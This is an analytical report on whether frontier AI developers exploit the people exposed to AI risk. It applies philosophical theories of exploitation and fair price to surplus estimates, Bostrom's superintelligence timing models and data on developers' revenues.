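# Exploitation and the gains from AI: can people exposed to AI risk be wronged by a deal that benefits them?

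## What exploitation means and how a gain can be unfair

Moral philosophers use "exploitation" to mean taking unfair advantage of someone for one's own benefit. People make this accusation against sweatshops, moneylenders, drug companies that run trials in poor countries, and shopkeepers who raise prices after a storm. The concern is older than this use of the word. In the seventeenth century, John Locke held that it would be unjust for a merchant whose anchors normally sell for £100 to charge £5,000 to the captain of a ship in distress, even though the captain would pay and would be better off with the anchor than without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) retells the case.

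Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, raises a similar question. The companies that build it expose the public to risk, and they say that the public will gain. Even if the public does gain, someone who bears part of the risk might still complain that the companies kept too much, or that they had no right to take the risk on other people's behalf. In this report, *the exposed* are all the people who bear risk from frontier AI development, whether or not they use or pay for AI products. A *developer* is a company that builds frontier AI, together with the owners who profit from it.

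### Taking advantage, fairly and unfairly

Nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a gap in an opponent's defence, so exploitation in the moral sense must involve more than using a weakness. Vrousalis (2017), in *Exploitation*, a review of the field, starts from a deliberately bland definition, on which A exploits B when A benefits from a social relationship with B by taking advantage of B. Nearly every purchase involves a benefit and a relationship, so the definition depends on what counts as "taking advantage", and theorists disagree about that.

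One person can profit from another's desperation without taking unfair advantage of them. Alan Wertheimer, the political theorist whose 1996 book *Exploitation* shaped much of the later debate, gave an example in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Exploitation*. A surgeon offers a life-saving operation for a reasonable fee. The patient agrees only because the alternative is death, but the surgeon does not exploit them.

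In *Exploitation in Clinical Research*, a lecture at the US National Institutes of Health, Wertheimer (2014) also distinguished taking unfair advantage of a person from taking advantage of an unfairness the person has already suffered. Suppose a firm unjustly fires a lawyer who earned $150,000, and a community college then offers the lawyer a teaching job at $30,000. The college profits from an injustice, but if it pays everyone $30,000 for that job, it is hard to see what it has done wrong. Many people exposed to AI risk are unable to bargain because of poverty or weak government. Developers caused little of either, so they could offer a similar defense, but it helps them only if their own terms are fair.

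### Neighbouring wrongs

Exploitation differs from discrimination, abuse and neglect because it requires the exploiter to gain. An employer who turns someone away because of race discriminates, but ordinarily gains nothing by it. Teachers who insult medical students abuse them, while a hospital that works its interns long hours for low pay may be exploiting them. Neglect involves no dealing at all. A firm does not exploit unemployed people by failing to hire them, yet they may well be worse off than its underpaid staff, so exploitation is not always the worst thing that can happen to a person. People whom AI products never reach might complain of neglect, and also of exploitation if they bear some of the risk from which a developer profits.

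Coercion is a fault in how someone obtains agreement. *Payment in challenge studies*, a paper on paying volunteers in infection trials, sets out Wertheimer's test, under which a proposal is coercive if it would leave the person worse off than they would otherwise be and they have no reasonable alternative to complying. A gangster who demands $100 a week for not bombing a shop is coercive by this test, but a cleaner who asks $100 a week to sweep it is not, even if the shop badly needs sweeping. Exploitation can occur without any threat, as with the captain and the anchor. Vrousalis adds that coercion can occur without exploitation, as when a mugger with a gun robs someone, which is a different wrong.

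Exploitation also needs to be distinguished from excessive risk, because the two charges are easily confused in the case of AI. Erik Malmqvist, in *(Mis)Understanding Exploitation*, criticised a group of research ethicists who held that a trial avoids exploiting its participants if, among other things, the value of the knowledge for future patients outweighs the participants' risks. Malmqvist's counterexample is an industrialist who employs a worker in dangerous conditions for very little pay, then buys better machines. Profits rise, but the worker's hours, pay and danger stay the same. Nobody would think the worker less exploited than before, and many would think the worker more exploited. Giving the extra profit to charity would not make the worker less exploited either. Large benefits to other people might justify the arrangement, but that is a different defence from denying exploitation,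 and a developer who answers people exposed to AI risk by pointing to what others will gain has to make it openly.

### Harmful and mutually advantageous exploitation

Slavery leaves the slave worse off than if the master had never appeared. Wertheimer's lecture called such harmful, nonconsensual exploitation "a no-brainer", since the harm and the lack of valid consent are enough to condemn it. Philosophers disagree about mutually advantageous exploitation, which leaves the exploited person better off than they would have been without the deal. Suppose a trader charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for some water, and the hiker pays and lives. Malmqvist and Szigeti (2019) describe factory workers in dire poverty who understand what the job involves, accept it without pressure or deceit from the employer, and gain from it. Many people would say the employer still wrongs them.

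Whether a case belongs in one group or the other depends on its net effect. Every trade involves giving something up. A buyer would rather have the goods for free, and a worker would often rather be at leisure, but we don't call that harm when they gain more than they give up.

Some writers use "exploitation" only for harmful dealings, so by their definition a deal that benefits both sides cannot be exploitative. Wertheimer replied that this definition doesn't settle whether such a deal is wrong. Even if we don't call the desert sale exploitation, we still have to ask whether the trader did wrong and why.

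### Surplus and the two baselines

If both sides gain from a deal, any unfairness in the outcome must lie in how they split the gain. Economists call the total net gain from a deal its surplus. In the sale of a used television, the seller might be willing to accept $50 or more, and the buyer to pay up to $100. These limits are their reservation prices. At a price of $75, the seller gives up something worth $50 to them and the buyer gets something worth $100 to them, so each comes out $25 ahead and the surplus is $50.

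If the price rises to $95, both sides still gain, the seller by $45 and the buyer by $5, and the surplus is still $50. A price change between the two reservation prices only moves surplus from one side to the other.

The exploiter can be the party who takes less of the surplus from a deal. When a surgeon overcharges for a life-saving operation, the patient benefits far more than the surgeon but is still the one with the grievance. Wertheimer thought this was typical, because the exploiter's power over the other side comes from having less to gain and being able to walk away easily.

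The case of the overcharged patient needs a second point of comparison. The first is the no-dealing baseline, which is how well off a person would be if the other side had done nothing. The second is the fairness baseline, which is how well off that person would be if the dealing had been on fair terms. Wertheimer's example is a hardware store that raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 when a blizzard hits. If the shovel is worth $40 to a customer that morning, buying it leaves the customer $10 better off than the no-dealing baseline. If $15 was the fair price, the same purchase also leaves the customer $15 worse off than the fairness baseline.

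The gap can be much wider. Vrousalis imagines two people living off common land with 5 units each. One of them encloses the land and hires the other, who does all the work. The owner ends up with 100 units and the labourer with 6. The labourer has 1 unit more than before the enclosure, but 47 fewer than the 53 each would have had under an equal division.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that someone in the customer's position has no grievance, because the customer gained and so the store's profit did not come at the customer's expense. If the sale was wrong at all, he thought, it was a "free-floating evil", bad for nobody in particular. Wertheimer replied that another arrangement was possible in the blizzard, a sale at $15, and that the customer is worse off for not getting it. He contrasted this with a case in which two patients need blood and the only blood available suits one of them.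 Giving it to that patient takes nothing from the other, whom no possible arrangement could have helped.

The reply is good, but it depends on the fairer sale having been possible. If the store had paid $28 for the shovel, the customer could hardly complain about not getting it for $15. The reply also assumes that someone can say what the fair terms were. Wertheimer used the price in a hypothetical competitive market, and others have proposed quite different measures. Finally, defenders of the nonworseness claim deny that the store acted morally worse than it would have by staying shut, and a loss against the fairness baseline does not show that they are wrong.

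### A project worth 100 units

The same arithmetic applies to AI. In an invented example, an AI project creates 100 units of value. People exposed to its risks receive 30 units and bear an expected loss of 10. An expected loss is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units is an expected loss of 10. The developer receives the other 70 units and spends 20, which includes the cost of capital, the return investors need to fund the project. The remaining 50 units are therefore more than the developer needed to finance the project.

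| | Receives | Bears | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exposed | 30 | 10 (expected loss) | 20 |
| The developer | 70 | 20 (spending) | 50 |
| Together | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The surplus is 70, and the developer takes about 71% of it. The exposed people are 20 units above the no-dealing baseline, which is zero here. Whether they fall short of the fairness baseline depends on what fairness requires. If it requires an equal split of the surplus, they should net 35 and are 15 short. If it entitles them to 20 or less, they have no complaint about the division, and the surgeon's case shows that the developer's 71% share is not enough to make it unfair. But the developer cannot claim that better terms were impossible, because it could hand over 15 units and still net 35.

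The case simplifies reality by treating the exposed as one party. The group could have a net gain of 20 while some of its members lose heavily, and for them the deal would not be mutually advantageous. The case also counts an expected gain as a gain, but if the 1% chance comes up, the exposed will have received 30 units and lost 1,000.

People exposed to AI risk also never agreed to a deal, whereas the television buyer could have refused one. Wertheimer's lecture distinguished harmful exploitation without consent from beneficial exploitation with consent. The AI case falls between the two, because the exposed gain in expectation but nobody asked for their consent. His encyclopedia entry does allow for exploitation that involves no choice by the victim, as when someone sells photographs of a person who never finds out.

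A developer that neither removes a risk nor pays people to bear it keeps the money that either would have cost. That looks like a benefit drawn from their exposure, at least to anyone who accepts that putting a person at risk is a way of dealing with that person. A sceptic could object that the risk is a mere by-product, like smoke from a chimney, so the developer gains nothing *from* the exposed. But the developer saves money by leaving them exposed, even if the risk is a by-product.

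We can ask whether this division wrongs the people exposed to the risk, and separately whether a fair division would remove every wrong. According to Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, most philosophers hold that an unfair distribution of benefits is at least part of what makes exploitation wrong. If it were the only thing that made exploitation wrong, a transfer of the right size would end the exploitation. Ferguson's own view is that valid consent cancels the wrong of an unfair division, but this gives little defence to a developer whose project put people at risk without their consent.

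Vrousalis, one of the exceptions Ferguson names, thinks exploitation is wrong because it involves domination, which roughly means being subject to someone else's power without being able to check it. A larger payment might not reduce that power. Malmqvist and Szigeti argue that exploitation damages the relationship between the parties as well as the distribution, so redistribution is necessary to repair the damage but not enough. Other theorists look beyond individual deals to the rules and property holdings that make them possible.

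Even a clear yes to the first question would leave open how wrong the exploitation is and what third parties such as the state may do about it. Wertheimer called the first its moral weight and the second its moral force. *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* (Richard, 2021) quotes a description of moral weight as "the intensity of its wrongness". The hardware store owner may have behaved badly over the shovel even if the police have no right to intervene.

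## Do the exposed gain from frontier AI, and who takes most of the gain?

The charge that developers exploit people while benefiting them assumes that the people exposed to AI risk benefit on balance and that developers keep most of the gain. If the exposed lose on balance, the charge becomes a simpler one, that developers harm people for profit. If developers keep only a small part of the gain, anyone who calls the division unfair will need a reason other than the size of the developers' share.

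### The case that people alive today would gain

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that people alive today could gain from superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly everything, even if it carries a very high risk of killing them. About 170,000 people die every day, so people are also at risk without superintelligence. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. In this paper, he counts only the interests of people who already exist.

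The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, and 1 divided by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

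(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. At a risk of 90%, for example, expected remaining life would be 140 years, more than three times what it is now, although nine times out of ten everyone would be dead.

The 97% figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success raised the number of years people could expect from 40 to only 60, the highest risk worth taking would fall to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good, it would be 67%.

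The threshold also falls if people care less about distant years. At the 3% annual discount rate Bostrom uses, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years of life today, and a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33, so a launch is worth a risk of up to 44%.

Extra years may also matter less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. Bostrom models this with a figure from health economics, under which doubling the length of a life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. The table applies each assumption separately to the choice between launching now and never launching.

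| Highest risk worth taking | Success brings 60 years | Success brings 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 33% | 97% |
| Extra years count for less | 26% | 93% |
| 3% discount rate | 15% | 44% |

Critics have called the 1,400 years arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary and said it illustrated how life expectancy could rise even at high risk. With a 3% discount rate, the exact number hardly matters once it is large, since even endless life would raise the threshold only from 44% to 45%. But with 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would be 15%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on whether superintelligence would defeat ageing, and nobody has shown that it would.

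### Expected gains and actual ones

Life expectancy is an average, and an average can rise while almost everyone loses. In a footnote, Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. An offer to give a randomly chosen 3% of people 1,400 years each and kill everyone else today would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 42, so it passes the same test as a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the offer monstrous. Some critics think the gamble is even worse, because the offer at least leaves survivors, though that depends on how much people not yet born should count.

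Bostrom answered that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. There may also be reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to progress. A lottery that gives everyone equal chances still ends in extreme inequality, which matters to people who care about how lives actually turn out. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom added that anyone choosing a timeline all things considered would have to weigh important factors that the paper leaves out.

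These replies are a fair defence of the model, but they are less useful for defending a developer. "Allowing technology to progress" describes a government that decides not to step in, whereas a developer creates the risk by building the system.

A launch that benefits the average person can still leave others worse off. Suppose success would add 20 years to every life and the risk of universal death is 30%. Someone with 40 years left can then expect 0.7 × 60 = 42 years, a small gain. Someone with 10 years left goes from 10 to 21. But a young person with 60 years left goes from 60 to 56, so the launch is not mutually advantageous. Bostrom accepts that interests differ, and says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

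Nobody receives an expected gain, either. At a 50% risk, expected remaining life is 700 years, but people either die immediately or live about 1,400 more years on average. A developer might truthfully tell people beforehand that the bet is in their favour, but if everyone dies, there is nobody left to compensate.

### The patient who was never asked

A heart patient can refuse the operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but says it seems reasonable to ask for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that someone can still work out the tradeoffs to inform whoever ought to decide.

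That answer is enough if the question is only whether people would benefit. A surgeon can correctly predict that an operation will prolong a patient's life without having permission to perform it. But Häggström also doubts that a count of life-years captures what people want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, not a survey result, but it bears on the benefit as well as on consent. People who care more about their children's future, or about the world staying recognisable, may not regard a longer expected life as a gain if it comes with that risk. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since the old worry about their grandchildren and the young about their grandparents, but his argument covers only concern for people already alive.

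### Better than no AI, or better than safer AI?

The "now or never" comparison is also unusually favorable to a developer. In Bostrom's second model, safety research reduces the risk each year while people keep dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when another year of waiting would do as much harm through those deaths as it would prevent by lowering the risk.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. During the first year of waiting, the risk drops by five percentage points, while about 2.5% of people die of other causes, so waiting is worth it. Under the formula, the best launch date is a little over nine years away, when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

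| | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|
| Never launch | 40 years |
| Launch now at 50% risk | 700 years |
| Launch after about nine years at 19% risk | about 910 years |

On these assumptions, a developer who launched now would leave people 660 years better off than with no superintelligence, but 210 years worse off than with a more careful schedule. They would be like the customer who paid $30 for the snow shovel. This doesn't settle whether fairness entitles them to the more careful schedule. Waiting would also harm people, since about a fifth of those alive today would die before the launch.

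In the same model, launching at once is best if the starting risk is low or safety progress is very slow. In Bostrom's more elaborate versions, the best course is often to move quickly until the technology exists, then pause for months or a few years while researchers test the actual system. These versions also allow for medicine improving by other means. If an anti-ageing treatment arrived without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer for a safer launch. Bostrom does not recommend any particular policy on this basis, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

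The comparison changes again for a single developer. If one company stopped work, its competitors would probably carry on, and the exposed would still face much of the risk and receive much of the benefit. The no-dealing baseline for that company is therefore a world with slightly later or different AI. The company can't claim credit for all the benefits superintelligence might bring, though by the same reasoning it isn't solely responsible for the risk.

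### How much innovators usually keep

Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch might profit disproportionately, but puts the matter outside the paper's scope. Past innovation gives one indication of how the gain might be shared. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business since the Second World War had captured only about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations. They captured about 7% at first, but that share then shrank, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Most of the gain went to everyone else, largely through cheaper and better products.

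In the previous section's hypothetical AI project, which had a surplus of 70 units, a 2.2% share would leave the developer with about 1.5 units instead of 50. But the historical figure is an average over a whole economy, and some innovators kept far more. Frontier AI needs enormous investment, which could keep competitors out and let developers keep a larger share for longer.

### What users gain today

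Economists have also tried to measure the consumer surplus from current AI tools, which is the difference between what the tools are worth to users and what users pay for them. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,000 American users in March 2026. They asked each user whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for a month in exchange for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They then estimated how much the tools were worth to users from the share who refused each amount.

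The average was $124.50 a month, which across 115 million users makes a consumer surplus of about $172 billion a year. An earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue for the main developers. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, gives an updated figure of $183 billion for July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

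Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion with worldwide consumer revenue of about $14.2 billion in 2025, and conclude that consumers get most of the gain. Even if all that revenue had come from Americans and none had gone to costs, users would still have had about 92% of the combined total.

The estimate could be too high or too low. People answering a survey may not behave as they would with real money at stake. The question also asks each person to give up the tools alone. Almost half the respondents used AI at work, and some of them may have wanted a large payment because their colleagues would keep the tools. Such a payment partly measures the disadvantage of falling behind, which would disappear if everyone gave up the tools together. The estimate could be too low because 12% of respondents turned down even $500, and the calculation counts no value above that amount.

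The comparison with revenue is less secure because it leaves out sales to businesses. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly by charging for the amount of data its models processed. That quarter's revenue exceeds the $14.2 billion that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used for the whole industry's consumer sales in a year. Businesses that buy AI presumably gain from it too, and may pass part of the gain to their customers, but the survey doesn't measure that either.

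### Revenue, profit and market value

Developers keep less than their revenue because they also have large costs. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that same quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the one before (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, but the company had lost $13.5 billion in its latest quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Judged by current operating results, these two developers are capturing none of the surplus, but that understates their position because much of the spending is meant to bring profits later. Some of the spending also becomes profit for the companies that supply chips and data centres, which is part of the producers' gain even though developers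 don't receive it.

Investors expect Anthropic to make large profits. When it sold shares to the public in November, raising $81 billion, the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, Landymore reported. That value reflects the profits investors expect over all future years, whereas the $183 billion is the gain to all American users in a single year, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If investors wanted a 10% annual return and expected no growth, $1.5 trillion would correspond to profits of $150 billion a year.

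Even the yearly figure would not be a share of surplus. Part of a company's value comes from money that investors put in, which is a cost to them. Some of its expected profit may also come at the expense of competitors, or of workers whose wages fall, and such profit transfers money without adding to the total gain.

Investors can be badly wrong as well. Nordhaus worked out what might have justified the rise in technology shares between 1995 and 2000. According to NBER's summary, if productivity growth in the new industries had jumped from 5% to 15% a year at no cost, they would at first have added about $75 billion a year in surplus. If entrepreneurs had been able to keep 90% of it, their companies' value would have risen by $6 trillion, close to the actual rise. But 90% is about forty times the share that innovators had kept in the past.

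Labour's share of national income, the part that goes to workers in pay and benefits, is also a poor guide. A fall in that share would mean that other incomes had grown faster than pay, but the extra money could have gone to landlords, banks or chip makers. Workers might also earn more, and gain as users of AI, while their share fell.

The evidence suggests that developers do not capture most of the gain from frontier AI in consumer tools. How the gain is split in business use is unknown. The split could shift toward developers if AI came to replace most workers, because AI's owners would then have far more bargaining power than earlier innovators had.

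### Users and the exposed

Not everyone who bears the risk shares in the gain to users. By Brynjolfsson and colleagues' figures, about 91 million Americans aged 18 to 64 do not use generative AI. Some may benefit indirectly, through cheaper services or better medicine, but none of the $172 billion goes to them. Among users, the gain is very uneven. Half would give up the tools for a month for about $11, and if every user valued them at that amount, the total would be only about $16 billion a year.

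The estimate also leaves out harms to other people and the risk of catastrophe. As a rough calculation, suppose people want $10 for every one-in-a-million chance of death they accept, which is in the range that American regulators use. The median user's gain of about $137 a year would then compensate for an annual risk of roughly 1 in 73,000, and the average user's gain of about $1,500 for 1 in 6,700. A one-off risk of 1%, the lowest starting value in Bostrom's models, would require $100,000 per person at that rate. If the risk is anywhere near that level, the gain from today's chatbots is far too small to compensate for it, and the claim that exposed people gain overall depends on cures and other benefits that have yet to arrive.

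## Wertheimer's account of mutually advantageous exploitation

Even if people exposed to AI risk gain overall, developers might still be taking unfair advantage of them. Wertheimer's *Exploitation* is mainly about deals that both sides agree to and gain from. People exposed to AI risk haven't agreed to a deal, so the theory doesn't fit their case exactly, but it offers a test of whether the terms of a beneficial deal are fair.

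### What makes a deal exploitative

Wertheimer and the philosopher Matt Zwolinski wrote in the 2012 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on exploitation that the exploiter must gain from the other person, and that the gain must be unfair. It may be unfair because it was wrong to profit from the act at all, or because the profit is too large compared with what the other person gets.

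According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, someone who gains unfairly from a deal has exploited the other side even if unforeseen costs later wipe out the gain. By the same reasoning, an operating loss like Anthropic's doesn't show that a developer gained nothing by exposing people to risk. It is less clear whether someone who tries to gain and fails completely has exploited anyone, such as a factory owner who works people ruthlessly to make goods that turn out to be worthless.

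The effect on the other person can be good, bad or neutral. A driver in thick fog who follows another car's taillights uses the other driver without making them better or worse off.

Consent matters because people are free to give things away, so a hospital doesn't exploit its volunteers just by not paying them. Consent obtained through threats or fraud doesn't count. If a seller winds a car's odometer back from 90,000 miles to 50,000, a buyer who then pays $10,000 for it hasn't validly consented. But many people accept bad terms knowingly and sensibly because their other options are worse. Marxists tend to say that workers who do this are forced and therefore exploited, while libertarians say that they are not forced and therefore not exploited. Both assume that a voluntary deal can't be exploitative, and Wertheimer and Zwolinski rejected that assumption. The captain of Locke's distressed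 ship can be rational and well informed in paying £5,000 for an anchor, and the price can still be unfair.

### Rich victims and poor exploiters

Wertheimer judged each deal by its terms, not by the parties' wealth. A shopkeeper who charges an exorbitant price for a snow shovel may be exploiting a customer who is much richer. Two very poor people can trade fairly even if neither can meet the other's basic needs.

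This rests on the idea that a price can be unfair when the distribution of wealth is fair, and vice versa. *The Paradox of Exploitation* (Ferguson 2013) calls this view dualism because it has one set of principles for a society's institutions and another for individual dealings. Locke reasoned similarly about wheat. According to *Euvoluntariness and just market exchange* (Guzmán and Munger 2013), he thought that selling wheat cheaply to the poor was charity, which is admirable but not a duty. He even thought that charging the rich 10 shillings a bushel and the poor 5 would be unjust to the rich, "for Justice has but one measure for all ...".

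On this view, the wealth of a developer's owners might be a good reason to tax them, but it is not evidence that the developer exploited anyone. Some philosophers, including G. A. Cohen, reject dualism and hold that the principles for judging institutions also apply to what people do within them. Ferguson argues that if they are right, Wertheimer's test fails as a principle of fair dealing, but finds their arguments only fairly convincing, not decisive.

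### The fair market price

Wertheimer defined the fair market price as what "an informed and unpressured seller would receive from an informed and unpressured buyer" in a competitive market with many buyers and sellers. The market is hypothetical, but its price can be estimated, much as a valuer can estimate what a house that is not for sale would fetch in an ordinary sale. Wertheimer claimed that this price may well be non-exploitative, because neither side profits from a special weakness in the other's judgement or situation. He did not claim that it is just, all things considered.

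Richard adapts one of Wertheimer's examples to show how competition has this effect. A motorist stuck in a snowstorm would pay up to 100 denarii for a tow, and a passing driver would do the job for as little as 50. If nobody else is around, the driver can charge 100. If a second driver who would also accept 50 arrives, the two undercut each other until the price falls to 50. The motorist needs the tow as badly as before, but neither driver can charge extra because of that need.

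A fair price can still cover the cost of being ready to help. In passages Ferguson quotes, Wertheimer accepted that weekend skiers may have to pay more, because ski areas build enough lifts for their busiest days. A taxi fare from the airport can likewise cover the time the driver spent waiting.

### An anchor at sea and corn in a famine

To apply the standard to Locke's captain, suppose the ship and its cargo are worth £20,000 and will sink without an anchor, and the merchant is willing to sell one for the usual £100. The surplus is then £19,900. At a price of £5,000, the merchant gains £4,900 and the captain gains £15,000, about three-quarters of the surplus. The price is still unfair because the captain would have paid about £100 if other sellers had been nearby. An equal division of the surplus would require a price of £10,050, about twice the price that Locke called unjust.

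£100 may be a little low. If merchants carry spare anchors for emergencies, a competitive price at sea would cover the cost of carrying them, just as the taxi fare covers the wait. That might justify £150 or £200, but hardly £5,000.

Locke treated a famine differently. A merchant sells corn for 20 shillings a bushel in Dunkirk, where people are close to starving, and the same corn for 5 shillings in Ostend, twenty miles away. Locke saw nothing unjust in this as long as the merchant charged everyone in Dunkirk the same price. Locke argued that if the merchant charged 5 shillings there, dealers would buy the corn and resell it at 20, so the hungry would pay just as much. He added that merchants lose money on some voyages and would stop trading if they couldn't charge high prices on others.

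Wertheimer's standard leads to the same answer because the two prices have different causes, even though some people in Dunkirk may need corn more desperately than the captain needs an anchor. Corn is expensive there because the town has too little for everyone, and rival merchants would lower the price only if they brought more. The captain faces a high price because one seller has noticed his predicament, and a single rival with a second anchor would bring that price down.

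Wertheimer's snow shovel example is harder to classify. A blizzard raises demand for shovels, so if the town has fewer shovels than customers, $30 could be the competitive price. The increase is unfair by this standard only if it depends on the shop's special position, for instance if snow has cut its customers off from other shops with plenty of shovels at $15.

Some sellers can also fairly ask for more than the market price. In another of Locke's cases, as Guzmán and Munger reconstruct it, similar horses sell for £20 at the nearest market, but an owner is so fond of one horse that it is worth £40 to them. A stranger in a hurry would pay £70. Locke thought £40 was the just price. The owner would refuse to sell for £20, but by charging £40 they only recover what the horse is worth to them and don't profit from the stranger's hurry.

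### Why should the market price be fair?

The philosopher Ruth Sample thought Wertheimer's standard too conservative, and complained that Wertheimer never explained why the market price should be regarded as the fair one. In the Pacific Rim countries where many sweatshops operate, the labour market is competitive, but workers far outnumber employers, so wages are low. Those wages would apparently be fair by Wertheimer's standard. Guzmán and Munger similarly conclude that, on Locke's view, even starvation wages would be just in a competitive market.

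Wertheimer could answer that the standard uses a hypothetical market, so it doesn't approve whatever existing markets produce. It would count against an employer who pays less because there is no other employer in town, or because workers don't know what others earn. Kuyumcuoğlu (2023), in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge in Sweatshop Labor*, suggests a further reply. If a competitive wage is too low to live on, something else may have gone wrong, such as colonial rule, corrupt government or famine, without the employer being an exploiter. This reply is consistent, but it means that many people who call sweatshops exploitative are complaining about something other than exploitation.

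It is also unclear which market to imagine. Kuyumcuoğlu considers a single worldwide market for garment workers. If wages depended only on how crowded a place was, the fair wage in Manhattan could be lower than in Brahmanbaria, a much less crowded city in Bangladesh. Workers in Manhattan might then count as exploiting their employers. A regional market avoids this result, but someone has to decide its ratio of employers to workers. If the right ratio is the one that produces a living wage, then the living wage is the standard of fairness and the imagined market is unnecessary.

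Some goods hardly fit into a competitive market. A porcelain collector needs one last piece to complete a set, and a shopkeeper who learns of this raises the price. Kuyumcuoğlu points out that collectors want such pieces because they are rare, so a market with many sellers of the same piece would change what the collector was buying.

### Fair pressure and fair ignorance

The requirement that buyers and sellers be informed and unpressured also seems too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of someone who forgets their lunch and is willing to pay more for a sandwich because they are hungry. Hunger puts pressure on them, but the higher price is not unfair. Knowledge can also be worth paying for, as when professors charge for theirs. Ferguson imagines a skilled collector who spots a baseball card at a flea market for $10 and knows that others would pay $20.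 The seller would have asked for more had they known this, but the collector worked to acquire that knowledge.

Wertheimer's defenders could say that pressure and ignorance count only when they are severe or come from an injustice. Charging the hungry person extra would look worse if someone had stolen their lunch. But then people need to know what justice requires before they can work out the fair market price.

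In another of Ferguson's examples, a thief steals a car and offers to sell it back to its owner for $10,000, its market price. The price is plainly unfair, since the owner shouldn't have to pay anything. A developer that wrongfully created a danger and then sold protection against it at a competitive price would be in much the same position as the thief.

The other example favours developers. In a village with five butchers and five candlestick makers, one butcher spends months learning to bake and becomes the only person selling bread rolls. The rolls cost more than they would if the other butchers baked too, but that doesn't seem unfair. A developer with a temporary lead could defend the high prices it charges for a better model in the same way. This defence covers the reward for its work, but not money it saved by leaving other people to bear a risk.

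### Efficiency and fairness

Richard explains why the standard is attractive. In a competitive labour market, an employer who could afford to pay more but didn't would lose workers to a rival who did. The market wage therefore looks like the fairest wage available, on any view of fairness, because if a fairer one were possible, some employer would already be offering it. On this reading, exploitation is unfair because the market is inefficient, so more competition could still improve the terms.

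Richard argues that this doesn't work for wages. Once hired, people leave the labour market and work under a manager. Firms organise work this way because constant bargaining would be too expensive. More competition might in principle produce a fairer wage, but at a prohibitive cost to everyone. So the efficient wage differs from the fair wage, and Richard concludes that efficiency is irrelevant to whether someone is exploited.

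The stranded motorist case gives a simpler reason to agree. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. A tow at 100 denarii is Pareto-efficient, and so is a tow at 50, because a lower price costs the tow driver exactly what it saves the motorist. Efficiency therefore can't explain why 50 is fair and 100 is not.

Wertheimer could drop efficiency and say that competition matters because it prevents one side from charging more because of the other's special need. That is a better basis for the standard, and it explains what is wrong with the £5,000 anchor. But it does not answer Sample's objection, because it gives no reason to think a competitive wage is fair when there are far more workers than jobs.

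### A market in permission to impose AI risk

No market in permission to impose AI risk exists, so applying Wertheimer's standard to frontier AI requires imagining one. The example below extends the standard to the invented project worth 100 units and is not a finding from the literature on exploitation.

In that project, the community exposed to the risk gained 20 units and the developer gained 50. Suppose the developer now needs the community's permission. It could pay the community up to 50 units before the project stopped being worthwhile for the developer. The community could give up to 20 units of its benefits to the developer before it would do better to refuse. The community's net gain could therefore be anything from 0 to 70 units.

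If several developers with equally good projects want permission from the same community, they will outbid each other until the winner keeps almost nothing beyond its costs. If one developer can choose among several communities facing the same risk, the communities will undercut each other until one accepts benefits barely larger than its expected loss of 10.

| Imagined market | Net gain of the exposed | Net gain of the developer |
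|---|---|---|
| Nobody buys permission | 20 | 50 |
| Developers compete for one community | almost 70 | almost 0 |
| Communities compete for one developer | almost 0 | almost 70 |

The results are less extreme if the competitors are unequal. If the best rival project would create a surplus of only 40, the bidding would stop at about 40, and the winning developer would keep about 30.

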